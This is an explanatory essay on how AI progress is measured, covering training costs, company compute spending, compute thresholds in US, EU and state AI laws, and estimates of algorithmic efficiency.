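Computation gets cheaper every year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the computation a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 38% (0.14 orders of magnitude) a year. At that rate, training runs could grow fivefold in five years with no increase in spending. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls even faster, because methods also improve.

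Prices also vary at any one time. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (chip's top speed × share of top speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For Nvidia's H800, which has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, they assume that pretraining achieves roughly 15% to 35% of that speed and that each GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3. Within those ranges, a run of 10^25 FLOP could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

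A company that owns its chips pays no rental price, so outsiders have to guess what an hour of use costs it. AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for its TPU chips, but Carey thought Google's internal costs were about a tenth of that, or roughly $3 million. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so they have no purchase price either. Cottier and colleagues estimated that Google's 2021 TPU cost about $2,200 to make and that a GPU of similar performance would have sold for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean of the two.

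AI companies also kept most of their accounts secret, and the figures that became public were hard to compare. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind such sales and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for the computing and booked only 20% of it. Computing for these sales was therefore included in Anthropic's compute bill but not in OpenAI's.

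Scaling laws predict a model's loss from the number of operations used in training, or from the number of parameters and tokens. A forecaster who starts with a budget in dollars has to convert it into FLOP before using them.

Sometimes, though, cost is easier to estimate than operations. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips and the length of the training run than about FLOP, so it estimated the cost directly. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the middle values of those ranges gives about $390 million.

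### What GPT-4 cost

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 frontier models, which they chose by Epoch's top-ten rule. A company can use its chips again after a training run, so they charged each run only for the value the chips lost while it lasted:

cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

The chips lose value at a yearly rate of 0.32, assuming new ones improve by 38% a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, this means a chip worth $10,000 costs about 37 cents an hour. The value includes a share of the servers and networking, and the team added electricity separately.

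GPT-4 shows how much the answer depends on what one counts:

| What the figure covers | Estimated cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Loss of hardware value and energy, final run only | $40 million |
| Loss of hardware value, all experiments and training | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The purchase price of the hardware is what a new competitor would have to raise, while the hardware's loss of value during training is closer to what the run used up. Legislators who write a dollar threshold into law have to specify which cost they mean, including those who have combined it with a FLOP threshold.

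The cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Excluding models trained on TPUs has a larger effect on the trend, raising growth to about 3-fold a year.

Frontier training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year over much of the same period. Dividing that by the 2.4-fold yearly growth in spending suggests that developers got about 75% more operations per dollar each year, well above the assumed 38%. Part of the difference probably comes from chips that do less precise arithmetic at much higher speed, which the 38% excludes. Tracking only spending would have missed about 40% of the growth in compute, measured in doublings per year, though some of that growth took no extra effort to pay for.

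On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final run, the rest of the servers 29%, connections between servers 17% and energy 9%. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the team also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and research staff. Hardware made up 47–64% of that cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff figures include shares in the company and are rough. For three of the four models, the team knew only who had contributed, so it assumed that a typical contributor had spent a fifth of their working time on the project.

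### Carey's ceiling

Dollars have one clear advantage over operations for forecasting, which is that budgets run out. Carey used this in July 2018 to work out how long OpenAI's trend could last:

1. Compute in the largest runs was growing tenfold about every 0.97 years.
2. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years.
3. The cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
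4. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments. A private company might spend at most $20 billion on one project, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Costs would reach that level in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years.
5. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had once spent on the Manhattan Project. Costs would reach that in 5 to 6 years.
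6. If specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another 3 to 4 years, or about 10 in all.

Carey's third step mistakenly treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which makes the dates in steps 4 and 5 at most half a year earlier. With or without this correction, Carey's result conflicted with OpenAI's expectation, which Brockman had just told Congress about, that the trend would continue for five years on proven hardware.

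Developers fell behind the trend long before they reached these limits. At Carey's rates, the largest run of May 2020 should have cost between $200 million and $450 million. GPT-3 appeared that month, and Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware cost of its entire development at $4 million. Carey had warned that the dates were upper limits and that the trend might end sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected. The conclusion that growth would have to slow was right, but affordability can't have been the reason.

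No known run has come near $20 billion since. Extrapolating from GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues projected a run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027, though one may have happened earlier. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions for pretraining, that much compute would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion at rental prices. Grok 4 came seven years after Carey's calculation, and even the top of that range is about a seventh of Carey's limit for a private company.

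### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model that did about as well as GPT-4o on a range of benchmarks. DeepSeek set out its training cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
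| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 is 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, not a record of what the company paid. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the training of a separate reasoning model from which V3 learned during post-training.

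Many people repeated the number without those conditions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares it with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that V3 was far more cost-efficient. The top of that range is close to Cottier and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 with experiments included, so the comparison may count the cost of experiments for GPT-4 but not for V3.

The gap between V3 and GPT-4 is smaller when measured in operations than in dollars. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of Epoch's very uncertain estimate for GPT-4. The survey's dollar figures put V3's training cost at between a ninth and an eighteenth of GPT-4's.

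V3 still took relatively little compute to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better and was trained on superior chips. Both figures describe training runs rather than whole research programmes, so this elevenfold difference is much better evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency than the comparison with GPT-4.

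V3 also gives a small test of which measure is easier to predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to predict that the model took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours to train. The predicted hours are within about 10% of the number DeepSeek reported, but the predicted cost of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's figure because the paper assumes a lower price per hour.

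DeepSeek's spending on computing for the research behind V3 is unknown. The total would be about $25 million if the final run took the same share of research spending as at MiniMax, or about $45 million if it took the same share as at Z.ai. These estimates are rough because the shares cover all of each company's models over a year. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed American restrictions on chip exports for holding the company back. A budget is a poor guide to a company's compute when the company can't buy the chips it wants.

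### What the operations in a final run miss

A FLOP figure for one model can mislead, as GPT-5 shows. Its final training run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a chart of OpenAI's main models would suggest that the company was cutting back. But Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Much of the extra effort went into work outside the final training run, which the FLOP figure omits.

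Only about $500 million of the $5 billion that Epoch estimated OpenAI spent on training and research compute in 2024 went to final runs of released models. Epoch based the total on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch assumed two years, which made research compute $2 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion, and the share spent on final runs would fall from 9.6% to 8%. Experiments and other research would account for most of the spending in either case.

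Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies a ratio of about ten. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because some of that spending went to research unrelated to any released model and experiments use chips less efficiently. Still, the $90 million estimate for GPT-4's development may well be too low.

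A company's total spending also includes staff and data. Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data, and FLOP figures reflect how much data a model processed but not what the developer paid for it. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing gives an idea of the size of these other costs. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* that Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, an operating loss of more than $8 billion, and $7.33 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure. Revenue and loss together imply total costs of about $12.6 billion, so roughly 40% went to staff and other expenses.

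Working from press reports, Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion, only 7% below the figure in the prospectus. Its estimate of total costs, $9.7 billion, was much further off.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Epoch AI's Josh You used the new accounts to trace the company's growth. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Its spending was growing about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, which Epoch had estimated at 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so they reflect the growth of the company's business as well as its research.

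Other items in company accounts are even weaker measures of effort. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the value of financial instruments such as convertible notes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The operating loss was $693 million.

### How long spending can keep growing

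Company accounts also show how hard it is to keep paying for more compute. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. That is 48% of revenue. The share rose to 58% in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. By November, Anthropic expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Rubio-Licht (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that much of the company's revenue comes from usage not covered by long-term contracts.

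So far, lenders have been willing to cover the gap between spending and revenue. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion data centre programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme, much of it agreed before revenue rose sharply, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the next constraint on compute. The largest cloud companies have less financial room than they did, however. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

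If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling each year from $40 billion a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year around the end of 2028. Epoch AI described the whole industry's annual capital spending on AI in 2026 as approaching that amount. Carey's $20 billion limit now looks low for a company's total budget, but the reasoning behind it still applies. At fourfold annual growth, a limit ten times as high would postpone the slowdown by only 20 months.

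## Compute thresholds in law (2023–2026)

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report to the US government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The order made training compute, which forecasters had used as an indicator, a legal test. The European Union and two American states later adopted their own thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
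|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Adopt a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down | Vetoed September 2024 |
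| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety protocols | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models". Its text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines these mainly by what they can do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Nobody can check that before training a model, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set and regularly update technical conditions, and used 10^26 operations as the test until those were set.

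The lower limit of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order also required anyone with a computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second to report it. A cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about 39 days at a more realistic 30% of full speed.

No company had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024, so the general threshold was aimed at future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

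### What counts towards the EU's 10^25

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A developer can contest this presumption but has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk.

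The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the threshold. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

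The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. It also excludes the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

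The legal total can therefore be higher than the final-run figure that researchers usually publish. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The guidelines use a second number, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the number after deciding that the law should not cover the smallest models among its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research. It thus chose the number partly to fit the developers it wanted to regulate. A model can also exceed 10^23 FLOP without being general-purpose. For example, a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify,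 because it can only play chess.

### California and New York

The version of California's SB 1047 that an Assembly committee analysed covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

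A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. SB 53 has no test based on training cost. Instead, the National Law Review reports, the heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing their models' risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

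New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. As signed in December 2025, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have closed a gap in the EU's method of counting.

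In March 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lawmakers replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

In both states, the law now applies to developers that train a model above 10^26 operations, but the heaviest duties apply only to those with high revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train such a model and still avoid those duties.

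### Why regulators chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out the case for these laws in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute has several practical advantages over other measures.

Regulators can apply a compute threshold before a model exists. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so companies plan them carefully and can estimate the number of operations in advance. Companies can test a model's abilities only after training has begun, which is too late if the law is meant to protect the model from theft during training.

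Compute is also hard to disguise. A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has to train with less, which generally produces a weaker model. It could stay below a capability threshold by making the model do badly on the official tests while keeping its abilities. Such a threshold would give developers a reason to lower benchmark scores, which they normally have a reason to inflate. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

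A high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a fairly low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100. Few universities or small companies could afford such runs.

The European Commission uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help identify general-purpose models. It said that it could not list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure that developers can easily estimate.

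Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each link is imperfect. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter. Under their proposal, a company whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a full risk assessment.

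*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable tests until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves. If a threshold only triggers registration, including a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, which does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. This is a good argument for a low threshold, but it is weaker when a law requires expensive safeguards.

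### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, training methods and model designs all improve a model without necessarily adding compute. Techniques applied after training, such as letting a model reason at length or look things up, can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

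Hooker cites a public leaderboard of open models, where the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These examples show that small models improved, but they compare models by parameter count rather than training compute, and a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. The Commission's guidelines list a model with 600 million parameters at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and another with 3.8 billion at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The leaderboard is therefore weaker evidence against a FLOP threshold than against a limit on model size.

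Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur in models far below either threshold. The biological threshold looked especially arbitrary. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological sequences under half of the training data.

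The early laws also left unclear how to count training compute, including whether to include all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and how to treat several models that work together. Hooker warned that developers could exploit such gaps once the number had legal consequences. The Commission's guidelines have since settled some of these questions, but they create new boundaries, such as the one between generating data for a model and training its parent model.

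Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a poor measure of risk, but replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of the thresholds, which was to select models for more careful tests. A filter used this way doesn't need to rank models accurately. They also argued that techniques applied after training tend to improve all models, so a small model is unlikely to overtake one pretrained with many times more compute.

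Their reply answers the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless, since testing can show that. It deals less well with dangerous models below the threshold, because models that the filter misses may never be tested. The EU can designate such models individually, but only if it finds out about them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that heavy computation during use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, which makes this problem worse.

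Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and never more than about 14% in the large models they knew of. California and the EU count later training too, which has proved the better choice as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

### From legal test to headline number

The laws made compute more prominent as a measure of AI progress. Companies now had a legal reason to calculate it, and under the EU's guidelines they have to report it to two significant figures and explain their method. People also began to use the legal thresholds as labels for generations of models. Anthropic, for example, used the threshold in Biden's order when it told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model.

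The number also spread from one rule to the next. Hooker quoted the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that the values in the order had huge "signaling power", and thought they had probably influenced the EU. California and New York kept 10^26 even after the order was revoked. Later lawmakers had mostly copied the number rather than found new evidence for it, so their agreement made it look better established than it was.

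### How fixed numbers age

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and finds that the number added each year is growing. Regulators may lack the staff to supervise them all, and smaller companies may take on duties meant for the largest ones.

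Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. If it improves threefold a year, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. This appears to be a practical problem for the American laws, since Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its models that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Because of these two trends, regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, but raise it to avoid burdening more and more developers. Heim and Koessler noted that the right choice also depends on how well society adapts to AI and on what regulators learn about the models they already supervise.

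SB 1047's dollar test would have handled only the second problem. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so by 2026 the same sum would buy almost 3 × 10^26. The bill would have covered only models that met both its compute and dollar tests, so it would have exempted larger and larger training runs as prices fell.

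Lawmakers expected to revise their thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year but can only recommend changes.

Hooker preferred a threshold that adjusts automatically by selecting the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures rather than by compute alone. The EU already defines its poverty line similarly, as 60% of the median income. But to apply a percentile, regulators would need a nearly complete list of models, so many small developers would have to report theirs. The index would also bring back the problems of benchmarks, including the temptation for developers to make their models score badly on purpose.

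Heim and Koessler mentioned a simpler version, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Based on Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the EU and American thresholds. It would rise automatically as training runs grew, but it would do so even if better algorithms were making smaller models more dangerous.

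## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, so a given amount of compute achieves more each year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier but scores far higher on MMLU. A chart of training compute would show the two models at about the same level.

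Forecasters account for algorithmic efficiency by multiplying compute by an estimate of it. This correction is reasonable in principle, but the efficiency estimates are far less certain than the compute figures.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The 16-month halving time that Cotra relied on came from an OpenAI study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The study found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper.

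They held performance fixed at 79.1% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly with open-source code, and stopped counting once each one matched AlexNet:

compute = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × passes needed

AlexNet trained for 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, the best network of 2019, needed about 4 passes and half as much compute for each, so it was 22 × 2 = 44 times as efficient. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but 2.6 times as much compute for each, so it was only 4.3 times as efficient.

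The result depends on some details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly than usual when they trained the later networks, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

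The choice of task matters more. In translation, the transformer matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. The method also can't measure progress that makes an ability possible for the first time. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up DQN, the Atari program, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute or more. Nobody ran that experiment, so efficiency trends don't include the gain.

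### Multiplying compute by efficiency

In effective compute, the unit of Davidson's takeoff model, a training run counts for as many operations as the base year's methods would have needed to match it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later trains another with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and methods that are three times as efficient. The old methods would have needed

4 × 10^25 × 3 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

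to match the new model. Compute has grown 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute has grown 12-fold. If both rates continue for three years, compute grows 64-fold and effective compute 1,728-fold.

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold increase in compute reported in "AI and Compute" by the 25-fold efficiency gain that image networks had achieved by 2018, and estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, since few of the largest experiments involved recognising images.

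OpenAI compared the correction to adjusting dollars for inflation. The main difficulty is also similar, because an efficiency rate depends on which task researchers hold fixed, just as an inflation rate depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket.

### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used perplexity instead of image labels. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same Wikipedia and newspaper texts. Then they fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

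L = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and n and d are the yearly rates at which methods become more efficient in their use of parameters and data. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the efficiency of compute grows at the rate n + d. It doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to growing 2.7-fold a year.

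The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency when extended over 2014 to 2023. Compute grew about a million-fold over those years, so it contributed more. But Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

Their formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. After a data update, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval for the same study, from 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

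Ho also led the later study *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which replaced perplexity with the capability score behind the ECI. It relates a model's score C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k is the effect of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers needed models of different sizes built with the same recipe, so that b would not vary. Only three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. The researchers then subtracted k ln F from the score of each leading model and found that the remainder, b, had risen by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

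e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

In this calculation, algorithmic progress is the part of the improvement that compute does not explain, so the estimate is larger when compute helps less. The slope from Llama 2 gives a 4-fold yearly gain, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

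| Performance held fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on images, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Perplexity on standard texts, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8- to 6.3-fold |
| Capability score across benchmarks, to 2025 | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Ho's own guess in 2026, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold (80% interval) |

Each row measures something different, so the rising estimates don't prove that progress has sped up. The last row is meant to include post-training, for which there is little public data.

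"Algorithmic" is also a loose name for what these studies measure. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gap. Distillation may explain some of it too. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was distilled from and took only 3% as much compute to train. But that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from that earlier training.

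### The falling price of a benchmark score

In September 2026 Epoch AI published *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. People can easily mistake this price decline, which is much faster, for another estimate of algorithmic progress. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

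The price of using a model differs from algorithmic efficiency, which concerns the compute needed to train one. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when competition cuts profit margins, or when a company sells below cost to win customers. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium only until rivals catch up.

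The price of using a model can fall even as training efficiency gets worse. By Chinchilla's formula, a model with 10 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 14 trillion tokens. Training it would take nearly 50% more compute than Chinchilla used, but because it would have a seventh of the parameters, it would need only a seventh of the compute for each token it processed in use.

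*The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper led by Hans Gundlach of MIT, tried to separate these causes. It looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an efficiency gain of around threefold a year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

### Gains that grow with compute

Multiplying compute by efficiency makes sense only if a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which looked for the inventions behind Ho's 22,000-fold gain.

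They first removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the compute. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, which was still about 290 times too small.

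Most of the missing gain appeared when the team trained models of increasing size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a fairly easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one, which took more compute to reach. The team then extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule. Moving to Chinchilla's rule multiplied that gain by 3.7 and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold, compared with perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP.

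On these figures, most algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 came from two changes whose value grew as companies spent more on compute. There is also no single rate of progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. If each model in a series of mixture-of-experts transformers is trained with more compute than the last, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at the twofold advantage that the team assumed for mixture-of-experts models.

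The evidence for the exact numbers is thin. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 rest on extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers. But the gap clearly widened within the tested range, which is enough to cast doubt on a single multiplier.

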